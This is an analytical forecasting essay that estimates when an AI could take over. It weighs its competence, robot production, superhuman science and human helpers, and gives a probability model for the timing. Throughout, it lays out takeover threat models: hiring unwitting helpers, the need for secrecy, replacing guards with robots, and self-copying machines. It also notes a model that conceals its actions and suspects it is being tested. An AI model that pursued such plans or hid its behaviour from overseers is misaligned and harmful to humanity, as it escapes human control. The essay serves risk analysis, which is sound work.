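The expert panel has been too cautious about benchmarks. Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked it about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. But the institute had found the same bias in earlier forecasts about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

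The panel's forecasts about time horizons may also be too slow. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos Preview came close to that before the survey had finished. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would pass eight hours within about six months of that measurement. The experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours is 2030, and the general public's is 2037.

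Forecasters who expect rapid progress have made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. By the AI Futures Project's own assessment, progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. If it continues at that pace, the Automated Coder will arrive in 2028. The group has also revised its dates repeatedly. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in three months, so it could easily move back.

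Progress on benchmarks has so far fallen between the two groups' forecasts, but at 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, it is much closer to Kokotajlo's expectations than to the panel's. This is a good reason to distrust the panel's late dates for programming. It is a weaker reason to distrust the panel's dates for AGI, because nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of when AI will match people across whole occupations. Even if the panel is wrong about every benchmark, it could still be right that benchmark scores are poor evidence of how well AI can do a job.

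### How good would an AI have to be?

The takeover argument depends on *C*, the date when AI is competent enough to plan and direct a takeover. None of the definitions in the table quite matches that level of competence. An automated coder might write excellent software but be very bad at managing a building site. AGI as the panel defines it is too demanding, since an AI does not have to outperform the best translators and tax accountants to run a workforce.

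An AI with money could also hire freelancers for skills it lacked, such as editing video or drawing up architectural plans, as managers do now. All 240 projects on the Remote Labor Index together cost their original clients about $144,000, less than many companies pay one senior engineer for a year. Gaps in its skills would therefore hardly slow the AI down, even if they kept it from counting as AGI on the panel's definition.

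An AI attempting a takeover would find it harder to hire someone to judge whom to trust, because that adviser would have to know the plan. It would also be competing with detectives, intelligence officers and security engineers, many of whom would have AI of their own. It would have to be far better than a competent employee at strategy, persuasion and security, which is why Karnofsky's argument assumes AI copies as able as the most capable people. A takeover would probably require less ability than the panel's standard in most occupations and more in a few.

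On that standard, *C* should come after the Automated Coder but could come well before AGI. The panel's record with benchmarks and the early signs that AI is speeding up research make the 2030s more plausible than 2050, while results from real workplaces make 2028 look too early. This estimate is loose because no published forecast covers this mixture of abilities.

Secrecy could push the date back, because an AI plotting a takeover would need to be much more reliable than one doing an ordinary job. An email sent to the wrong person can usually be fixed with an apology at work, but it could expose a conspiracy. Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5.2 was better at concealing its actions than earlier models, according to Denar.mk. Anthropic still considers its performance at covert action low. The company also says the model more often suspects that it is being tested than Anthropic's other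 recent models do, which makes its behaviour outside a test harder to predict.

An AI may therefore be able to manage large numbers of people openly, at an employer's request, years before it could recruit them in secret. By the time it could organize a conspiracy, many people might already be used to taking its instructions.

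## When will robots match a manual worker, and how many could be built?

Human helpers would bring a takeover forward only if competent AI arrives before enough capable robots do. Maintaining a national grid, for example, would require many robots, each with an electrician's skills. So *R*, the date when robots could supply enough physical work, depends on whichever takes longer to reach, the necessary skill or the necessary numbers.

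### What can robots do in 2026?

Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* reviews what robots can do without a person controlling them. Robots are best at getting around, and they already deliver food in several cities, carry goods through warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure. They can also handle objects reliably if somebody has arranged the workplace to suit them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stores a wide range of goods, but it works in an area closed to people and signals for human help when it can't handle an item.

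Robots do much worse at fiddly work and at jobs with many steps.

| Task | Best evidence | Speed | Epoch AI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick varied goods in a warehouse | over 99% reliable in commercial use | close to human | in production |
| Sort parcels on a conveyor belt | about 95% accurate in an hour-long company video | 4 times slower | validated in the lab |
| Open a lock with a key | demonstrations on two locks | 5 times slower | significant limits in the lab |
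| Connect the cables inside a PC | nobody has tried the whole task | unknown | significant limits in the lab |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | a robot positions planks while a person drives the screws | unknown | early research |

Epoch AI considers speed a smaller problem than transfer, the roboticists' term for handling new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. The robot that turned a key had probably trained on those particular locks. Folding laundry and tidying are the main exceptions, because robots from the company Physical Intelligence have done both in homes that were new to them.

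Tests in deliberately unfamiliar conditions support this. *X2Real* (2026) uses simulated tabletop tasks to compare four generalist policies, control programs meant to handle many different tasks. The developers' own program succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those it had trained on, but only 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. Another finished fewer than 5% of the tasks even in familiar conditions, though it often got part of the way. Simulations can differ from real life, but *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which ran more than 700 trials on real hardware for each of three tasks, also describes these programs as struggling in ordinary surroundings. Changing the camera angle, the table height or the wording of an instruction can be enough to make them perform worse.

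A company can redesign a warehouse around its robots, but nobody could quickly redesign every substation and cable tunnel. The repair work that keeps AI running is therefore among the hardest to hand over to robots.

Most humanoid robots are not doing manual jobs yet. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted about 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. A third went into entertainment and 27% into research and collecting training data. Manufacturing and logistics together took 17.7%, or about 3,900 robots worldwide. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another firm, Smart Analytics Global, which says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. "Commercial" may include greeting customers and guiding tourists,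 which would explain much of the difference. In December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) that Counterpoint considered humanoids in factories and warehouses to be still at the proof-of-concept stage.

### Hands, durability or software?

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the main obstacle is the sense of touch. He wrote the essay in September 2025 in response to Tesla and Figure, which train humanoids on videos of people using their hands. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record them and which features to preserve. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, and a video doesn't show how hard someone is gripping.

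Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and no robot hand has nearly as many. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, though his argument doesn't depend on that.

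The experiment shows that touch is very useful, but the woman lit the match without it. A robot that took four times as long as a person would be about as fast as the ones in the table, which would be fast enough for many jobs. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, adds that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. This suggests that good control can make up for poor hands, though it doesn't show that robots could easily do the same, because a person with a hook still has a human brain and can feel the pull on their arm.

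Some early signs also count against Brooks's ten-year forecast. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, according to Epoch AI. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that a Chinese company now advertises a robot hand with touch sensors over its whole surface, and says it has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands of various kinds. Both are companies' claims about their own products. Touch sensors also don't supply the training data that Brooks considers essential, although they make it possible to collect some.

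In their Asterisk interview, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about what else limits robots. Lee accepts that touch is a problem but gives as much weight to durability and repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying, however clever it is. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with a person's abilities and the 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots that could replace people.

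Ajeya Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies. Factories already make thousands of humanoids with arms, legs and cameras, and she expects better software to make them useful. She is less sure about hands, and would like to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be lowering the cost.

The test results mostly support Cotra's view of what limits robots today. In *X2Real*, the program controlling the robot failed much more often in unfamiliar conditions, though the robot's body performed no worse. Training data is also scarce. A large language model learns from trillions of tokens, while the largest collections for robots hold about a million recorded attempts at tasks, according to Stanford University's *Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*. But solving the control problem would not answer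 Lee's objection, because nobody has yet run humanoids hard enough in ordinary jobs to learn how long they last.

If Cotra is right, remote-worker AI could make robots useful almost as soon as it arrived. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate a robot. The definition of remote-worker AI also suggests this, since a person can steer a robot from a computer. People have handled radioactive material, built underwater structures and performed surgery this way. However, Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's guess that the remote-controlled demonstrations used to train robots are accurate only to within one to three centimetres, and operators can do little more with the robot's fingers than open and close them. An AI that only matched those operators could fold towels but not repair a circuit board.

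### From 16,000 humanoids to millions

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine how quickly factories could make robots if the software problem were already solved. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out the help that robots could give in building more robots.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
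|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor basis for a forecast. Production is easy to double from a few hundred, and most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or publicity. Extending the trends would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a number that Denain and Rivière call much more speculative than their projections for other robots. Production kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoids for the year. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000, but only half a million by 2030, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months from now on.

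The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which slow a fast, weak motor down so that it can move a heavy limb. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary gearboxes and four of a type called cycloidal. World output is about 3 million and 2 million a year, so either type limits production to

3 million ÷ 6 = 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Even that assumes that no other industry gets any gearboxes. Hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus could triple the number of gearboxes in each robot, so robots dexterous enough to satisfy Brooks might be the hardest to make in large numbers. But gearboxes are much easier to make than computer chips. The study projects that gearbox output will double by 2028 and double again by 2030 on current plans, and estimates that huge demand could raise it 10 to 30 times.

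Building the factories would also take time. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and 6–9 months is probably about the fastest possible in China. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, although converting a car factory can take as little as 6–10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

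None of this seems impossible, given how quickly industry has grown in wartime. American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and by 2.8 a year during it. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency.

The study imagines that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027 because they can suddenly do most manual work. It then estimates the rate of production at the end of 2030:

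- 1.5–3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable.
- 5–10 million a year is plausible if gearbox production expands aggressively and the new factories open on time.
- More than 15 million a year would need unusually good luck, and probably simple hands.

A comparison with past booms gives a higher range of 10–30 million robots a year, but it doesn't account for whether the parts would be available. The whole scenario also depends on the surge, and if robots are still used mostly to entertain visitors at the end of 2027, the three-year expansion will start later.

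An AI might replace its human guards with robots before it replaces its electricians, because patrolling a fence takes far less dexterity than repairing a transformer. A patrol robot can't arrest anybody, but companies already use four-legged robots for security and surveillance. The study's central estimate for the end of 2030 is 8–15 million of these robots a year.

### How long would 30 million robots take?

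Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. If the number is 30 million and one robot replaces one person, replacing them all would take three to six years at 5–10 million robots a year. Reaching that production rate would first take three years, so the total is six to nine years from the surge in demand, or slightly less because some robots would be built during the expansion.

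Those figures assume that production stops growing when it reaches 5–10 million robots a year. If it kept doubling every year, building another 30 million would take only about one and a half to two and a half years. If robots were slower than people, more of them would be needed, though they could also work longer hours. Epoch AI's review finds that robots are typically 3–10 times slower than people, but a robot working 20 hours every day would work about 7,300 hours a year, compared with 2,000 for a full-time employee. Replacing 30 million people would therefore take about 25 million robots at the faster end of that range and 82 million at the slower end. With steady production of 5–10 million a year, building them would take between two and a half and 16 years.

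Durability, which concerns Lee, also limits how many robots can work at once. With steady production, that number can't exceed annual production multiplied by the years each robot lasts. At 5 million a year, robots would have to last six years for 30 million to be working at once. If they lasted only two, the total would stop growing at 10 million. People could do the repairs, but then the robots would still depend on people.

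### What do forecasters expect?

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that, before 2030, a commercially available, general-purpose robot will be able to learn new tasks from video and cost under $20,000 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…*). That was up from 45% in October 2025. The price condition is the easier one to meet, because Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. A robot might also learn a few tasks from video and still be far less capable than a manual worker.

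Epoch AI and Metaculus released a series of robotics questions alongside the production study. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae* lists questions written by Yann Rivière, one of the study's authors, and some of them probably belong to that series. The table includes four of his questions and an older one about household robots from Metaculus (2024).

| What the question asks | Date of forecast | Estimate |
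|---|---|---|
| When will commercially available robots build IKEA furniture on their own? | October 2026 | November 2029 |
| When will commercially available robots build a personal computer on their own? | October 2026 | February 2030 |
| When will general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | October 2026 | August 2032 |
| Will an organisation or state launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | October 2026 | 60% |
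| When will someone develop a reliable and general household robot? | October 2025 | August 2032 |

These forecasts are much more optimistic than Brooks's or Lee's. They have also moved earlier. The estimate for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030 in June and six months earlier in October. But only 16 people had answered the question about houses, and 23 the one about computers. House-building is the closest of these tasks to general manual work, and even if robots could do it in 2032, it would take years to build enough of them to replace tens of millions of people.

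Professional forecasters disagree about the near future too. In comments on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Nathan Metzger calls it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030, while Ľuboš Saloky describes humanoids as still experimental. Rivière comments that replacing the 7 million people in these jobs would take many robots, however capable they were.

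The Metaculus date for robots building houses is 18 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 for AGI. Robots could build houses that long before AI matches people at office work, but the gap more likely arises because different groups answered different questions. It is therefore very little help in estimating how long an AI would need human helpers.

### Could AI engineers make it much faster?

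Binder thinks production would grow much faster once AI could do people's cognitive work. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the machines and buildings each industry needs. He calculates that if robots did all the work and nearly all output went into more machines, the economy could double about every year, or in somewhat under two years after allowing for construction delays. Davidson and Hadshar, the Forethought researchers, likewise estimate that the number of robots could double about once a year.

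A population of machines doubles in a year if it continuously produces new machines at about 70% of its current size per year, beyond those needed to replace worn-out ones, and each starts work immediately. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would be useless without extra workers. Binder's calculation assumes no new technology and allows for some jobs that only people can do. He argues that if one task in 20 still needed people, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

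But the one-year doubling time applies to an economy that already runs on robots. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its total output. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is close to the upper end of Denain and Rivière's estimates. His essay therefore supports a rapid but not immediate expansion after robots become capable.

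His case for rapid investment is also a little optimistic. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, which is correct if the robot works around the clock at human speed. At a third to a tenth of that speed, it would take 18 to 60 weeks, which is still an excellent return if the robot lasts that long.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of a robot economy within months assumes a superintelligence that would control the robots and direct the conversion of car factories. He told Rodriguez in September 2025 that learning to control the robots would be very quick and making enough of them would take longer. He argues that a robot economy might eventually double every few weeks or even every few hours, since grass and algae already grow at those speeds.

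The comparison with grass shows that such growth is physically possible, but it is little help in predicting the first few years, and Kokotajlo presents it as an upper bound. Converting car factories is more practical. A humanoid plant makes about as many robots per square foot as a car plant makes cars, so there would be plenty of floor space. The conversions would take 6–10 months at the pace of human engineers, and gearbox makers would also have to expand. Superintelligent engineers might shorten both jobs or design robots that need fewer precision parts. Remote-worker AI would supply many more engineers but not better ones, so Binder's estimate of several years seems more relevant to it than Kokotajlo's estimate of months. If superintelligence followed remote-worker AI within a year, the difference between them would hardly matter.

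### Why have delivery robots and driverless taxis spread slowly?

Robots are best at getting around, but even robots that do only that have spread slowly. Six years before his interview with Cotra, Lee visited a university where Starship's small robots were already carrying lunches along the pavement. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still an unusual sight. Lee suspects that repairs and low profits slowed their spread, since the hardware needed no breakthrough. Driverless cars also had a software problem. Ten years ago Waymo's cars handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. The technology now works, but Waymo still needs years to build cars and get regulators' approval.

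Binder accepts that delays like these could slow robots down, but says a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of long-run economic growth, but those few years make up most of the time an AI could save by using human helpers in a takeover.

Starship's experience may still be too pessimistic a guide, because a robot that could do most manual jobs would attract much more investment than one that saves a few dollars on a lunch delivery, and a government that feared losing a war would not wait for profits. Ukraine's drone makers started in workshops and reached more than 2 million small drones a year. Waymo's experience is a stronger reason to expect slow progress, because a robot repairing power lines would also need to act correctly far more than 99% of the time, and more money would not necessarily make it that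 reliable quickly.

Even the fastest of these scenarios begins with human labour. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Kokotajlo imagines a company paying millions of people to work under AI direction in special economic zones. An AI that wanted robots for a takeover would need human workers to build the first few million robots.

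## When could AI-driven science make both robots and helpers unnecessary?

Factories would need human workers to build the first few million robots, but a machine that could copy itself from common materials would need far fewer people. If the machine and each of its copies made one copy a day, there would be about a billion (2³⁰) machines after 30 days. Bacteria and algae already multiply like this. An AI that invented such a machine might get physical work done without a robot industry or a large workforce. The timing of a takeover would then depend on *S*, the date when superhuman science could supply enough physical work.

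A new weapon might let an AI defeat every army, but the AI would still need people to run the power stations. Self-copying machines might both defeat the armies and replace the workers, so they could make takeover and human extinction possible at about the same time.

### One person who doesn't know

Like Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects an AI to win with inventions beyond human science. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is the strongest statement of this view. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with an adequate channel to the outside world could easily "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". In his example, the AI uses the internet to get one person, who doesn't know an AI is involved, to carry out the first physical step. That step leads to microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

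Even this plan needs a human helper, though only briefly. Yudkowsky describes it as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, so showing that these particular machines are impossible would not refute him. But he would then need another example to show that intelligence alone can achieve so much so quickly.

He supports the general claim with examples of AI passing human limits. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaFold 2 predicted how proteins fold, which critics had doubted even a superintelligence could do. But a laboratory can't run experiments as fast as AlphaZero played games, and AlphaFold 2 learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that people had already measured.

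Yudkowsky also argues that a much more intelligent system could learn from much less evidence. A yes-or-no result can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so 20 perfectly chosen experiments could in theory pick out one design from a million equally likely ones. Real experiments are noisier, and the right design has to be among the million. Still, the theoretical minimum is so low that the number of experiments human scientists need may be a poor guide to how many such a system would need.

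### Which abilities come first?

Yudkowsky lists several AI abilities that would each be dangerous, including building tiny machines with a paid helper, creating a smarter AI on hacked computers, and manipulating people as if they were machinery, but he doesn't say in what order AI will acquire them. He thinks fast gains are likely and expects many problems with controlling AI to appear at about the same time. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which restates his case, is more explicit about speed, predicting that AI will vastly outperform people as soon as it can do science and engineering, or very soon afterwards. If that is right, *S* comes almost as soon as AI is competent enough for takeover, and human helpers save hardly any time.

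Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that AI systems might disempower humanity in an abrupt coup, but thinks it very unlikely that the first disaster will involve tiny machines made by a single, extremely powerful AI. He argues that by the time an AI can win that way, other AI systems will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. Companies train AI to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hide their abilities. An AI able to invent self-copying machines would therefore come after others that did slightly less impressive things.

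Christiano also expects AI to improve itself gradually, by doing research much as people do. He thinks AI with a humanlike mix of abilities would become superhuman at research and persuasion around the same time, and that either could come first. If anything, he leans towards research coming first, because companies will train AI mainly for that. Even so, an AI would need only ordinary persuasion to hire a laboratory.

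His order of events allows for a takeover that relies on people, but he leaves very little time for one. He thinks that letting AI control armed robots may speed up an AI coup, but by less than a year compared with a world where AI only does research. If armed robots would save so little time, human helpers probably wouldn't save much more.

Christiano gives most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky without detailed arguments. Progress since 2022 has looked more like Christiano's account than Yudkowsky's, because companies have released steadily more capable models. But we can't tell from this what will happen once AI does most AI research. The discussion around *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises the possibility that gradual progress will lead to an AI that can do research by itself, and that a jump to superintelligence will follow. In that case, Christiano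 could be right about the earlier period and Yudkowsky about the later one.

### Building a bird

Ajeya Cotra treats superhuman science as a path to self-sufficient AI, alongside humanoid robots. She told Asterisk that it is hard to justify giving this path a very low probability. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research that eventually produces small, partly biological machines that can copy themselves.

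Timothy B. Lee agrees that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might require a different paradigm that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes are more sophisticated than birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building an aeroplane that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Living things may have similar advantages over steel and plastic in other kinds of work.

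The comparison is a good reason to doubt that self-copying machines are only a small step beyond existing engineering, but it is less useful for estimating how long an AI would take to build them. Engineers have had little reason to build an artificial bird because aeroplanes already carry passengers, whereas an AI that wanted to stop depending on people would have a strong reason to build self-copying machines. Neither Cotra nor Lee estimates when an AI could do this.

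### AI science in late 2026

AI has made its clearest progress in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that only 23% of its experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI also claimed to have solved a famous open problem. A leading mathematician responded that he had been using the company's AI to work on the problem for some time, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

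Anthropic faced a similar dispute that month over a discovery in biology. It had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed an unusual repeating pattern beside the gene for one of them. Anthropic says such an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

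Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his group had already studied the system for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for work. He suspects that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to the Russian news site The Insider, Mestre also says his group analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic credits Claude with finding.

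Even if Claude found the pattern without help from Mestre's work, the discovery is far from superhuman science. Mestre says a human team had found essentially the same thing, and Anthropic doesn't yet know what the system does. Scientists outside the company called the work interesting but early, according to Scripps News. The search was extremely fast, but it used data that people had already gathered from sources such as the ocean and soil.

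Another experiment, described in Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, went beyond existing data by having two Claude models design proteins that stick to chosen targets, as many drugs do. The models worked with little human involvement after the first instructions. More than 20% of the designs worked, but the success rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Anthropic reported the results itself, though two outside laboratories did the physical tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

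AI companies also check whether their models could help people create new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Inventing something that could defeat every army or replace every worker is probably much harder than reaching that threshold, so the finding suggests that *S* had not arrived. But this is Anthropic's judgement of its own model, and the company has since released more capable ones.

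### Why proofs are easier than experiments

Experiments rarely give the quick, reliable checks that helped AI agents with Fermat's Last Theorem. They may take weeks and use up expensive materials, and they can fail because of a dirty instrument even when the idea is right. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that an AI could make similar progress in a field where it has to wait for experimental results.

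Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how AI would get past this problem. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that a million failed attempts at building tiny machines would be impractical, so an AI would have to build them by applying abilities it had learned elsewhere. He thinks general intelligence makes that possible, in which case success in mathematics is some evidence that success in other sciences is coming. Christiano expects developers to train AI on smaller tasks with quicker feedback and combine those skills in large projects, which would involve many people at first. If he is right, progress on small laboratory tasks such as protein design is a better sign than success in mathematics.

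By that measure, AI has a long way to go. Most of Claude's protein designs failed, and only laboratory tests could confirm which ones worked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best AI agents scored below 20% at replicating whole scientific papers. Newer models may do better, but replicating a paper is easier than discovering something that human scientists could not.

### What the panel expects

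The table gives the median expert forecasts from August and September 2025, published in *Wave 2* (2025) by the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

| What the question asks | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
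| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that involve AI | not asked | about 30% | not asked |

The panel may have been far too cautious about the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest open problems in mathematics. One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's September 2026 claim was about these equations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If the result holds up and counts as a solution, it came while the experts' forecast was still close to 10%.

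The drug forecasts are later partly because of regulation. One panellist noted that a new drug typically takes more than ten years to get through the US approval process. An AI attempting a takeover would not wait for approval, so these forecasts overestimate how long it would need to invent something. The share of papers that involve AI measures how widely scientists use it, and is only weak evidence of whether it can surpass them.

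A "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 comes closer to the capability in question. In it, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. It later revised its report because of an error in how it had framed the question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The 23% appears to be the share of panellists the average expert expected to choose the scenario, not the probability that it will happen.

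No good forecast exists for *S*. The panel's median of 2050 for AGI covers only non-physical work, and an AI could meet that definition without inventing anything that humans couldn't. Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025) quotes a researcher who finds it "almost certain" that AI will eventually make a Nobel-level discovery unaided, but human scientists make those too. The published arguments allow a delay of anywhere from almost nothing to several decades after remote-worker AI.

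### Who does the experiments?

Much of the delay would depend on how fast an AI could run experiments, which require physical work. Suppose an invention would take human scientists 30 years: ten of thinking, ten of laboratory work that more staff could speed up, and ten of waiting for things to grow or react. If AI made the thinking almost instant, 20 years would remain. The table shows how the remaining time changes with more laboratory staff or fewer experiments. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that cutting the number of experiments shortens the laboratory work and the waiting equally.

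| Experiments the AI needs | With the same number of hands | With ten times as many hands |
|---|---|---|
| As many as human scientists | 20 years | 11 years |
| A tenth as many | 2 years | 1.1 years |

Extra helpers save nine years in the first row but less than one year in the second. So human helpers matter most to this route if an AI would need more evidence than Yudkowsky thinks.

Robots could do some of the physical work in laboratories. The US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Synthetic Biology, and Robotics Combine to Improve Enzymes* (2026) describes researchers using AI with a robotic laboratory to improve industrial enzymes. According to The Insider, Anthropic is studying whether AI can run laboratory robots with minimal human help. But people still have to build and repair these laboratories, and they will probably be needed longer for unfamiliar experiments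 than for routine ones.

The AI might need only thousands of laboratory workers, compared with the tens of millions who keep AI running today. They would probably have to be trained staff, given how beginners did in the 2025 laboratory trial. Many would work for it willingly, since AI-directed research could also produce medicines. Scientists who recognised a dangerous project could still refuse or report it.

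People could therefore bring *S* forward. They could also provide an alternative to it from *P*, the date when they could do the physical work of a takeover themselves. Cotra's version of the path to *S* already includes people working in the laboratory, so a forecast of *S* based on it would include some human help even if the forecaster had left *P* out.

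## How far does the date move if people replace robots and new weapons?

A forecaster who already has dates for remote-worker AI, robots and superhuman science needs two more estimates to include human helpers. These are the time an AI would take to gather enough people and the probability that people would be enough without robots or new weapons.

### Two routes to takeover

AI could take over by the machine route once it is competent enough to direct a takeover and either robots or superhuman science can do the physical work. The helper route requires the same competence and enough time to gather people. But it might never work, because people might refuse to help, the authorities might stop those who do, or the helpers might seize power and fail to keep it.

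With *C*, *R* and *S* as before, the machine route opens at

*A* = max(*C*, min(*R*, *S*)),

and the helper route, if it works, opens at

*B* = *C* + *d*,

where *d* is the delay for gathering people. Let *q* be the probability that it works. Then takeover becomes possible at the earlier of *A* and *B* with probability *q*, and otherwise only at *A*. Like the dates themselves, *q* is about whether an AI could succeed, and doesn't include the chance that it would try.

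The chance that takeover is possible by year *t* is then

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*A* ≤ *t*) + *q* × [P(*B* ≤ *t*) − P(*A* ≤ *t*)].

The expression in square brackets is the chance that an AI has had time to gather people but still lacks the robots or new weapons. Human helpers make a difference only in that case.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that by 2035 AI will be competent enough and will have had time to gather people, and a 20% chance that the machine route will be open by then. The chance that takeover is possible by 2035 is then 20% + *q* × 40%, where *q* is the chance that people are enough. That is 20% if *q* is 0, 30% if *q* is 0.25, and 60% if *q* is 1.

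The next table adds invented numbers for other years.

| Chance that takeover is possible by | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 (machines only) | 5% | 20% | 40% | 55% | 2043 |
| *q* = 0.25 | 10% | 30% | 49% | 63% | 2040 |
| *q* = 0.5 | 15% | 40% | 58% | 70% | 2038 |
| *q* = 1 (people are certain to be enough) | 25% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 2034 |

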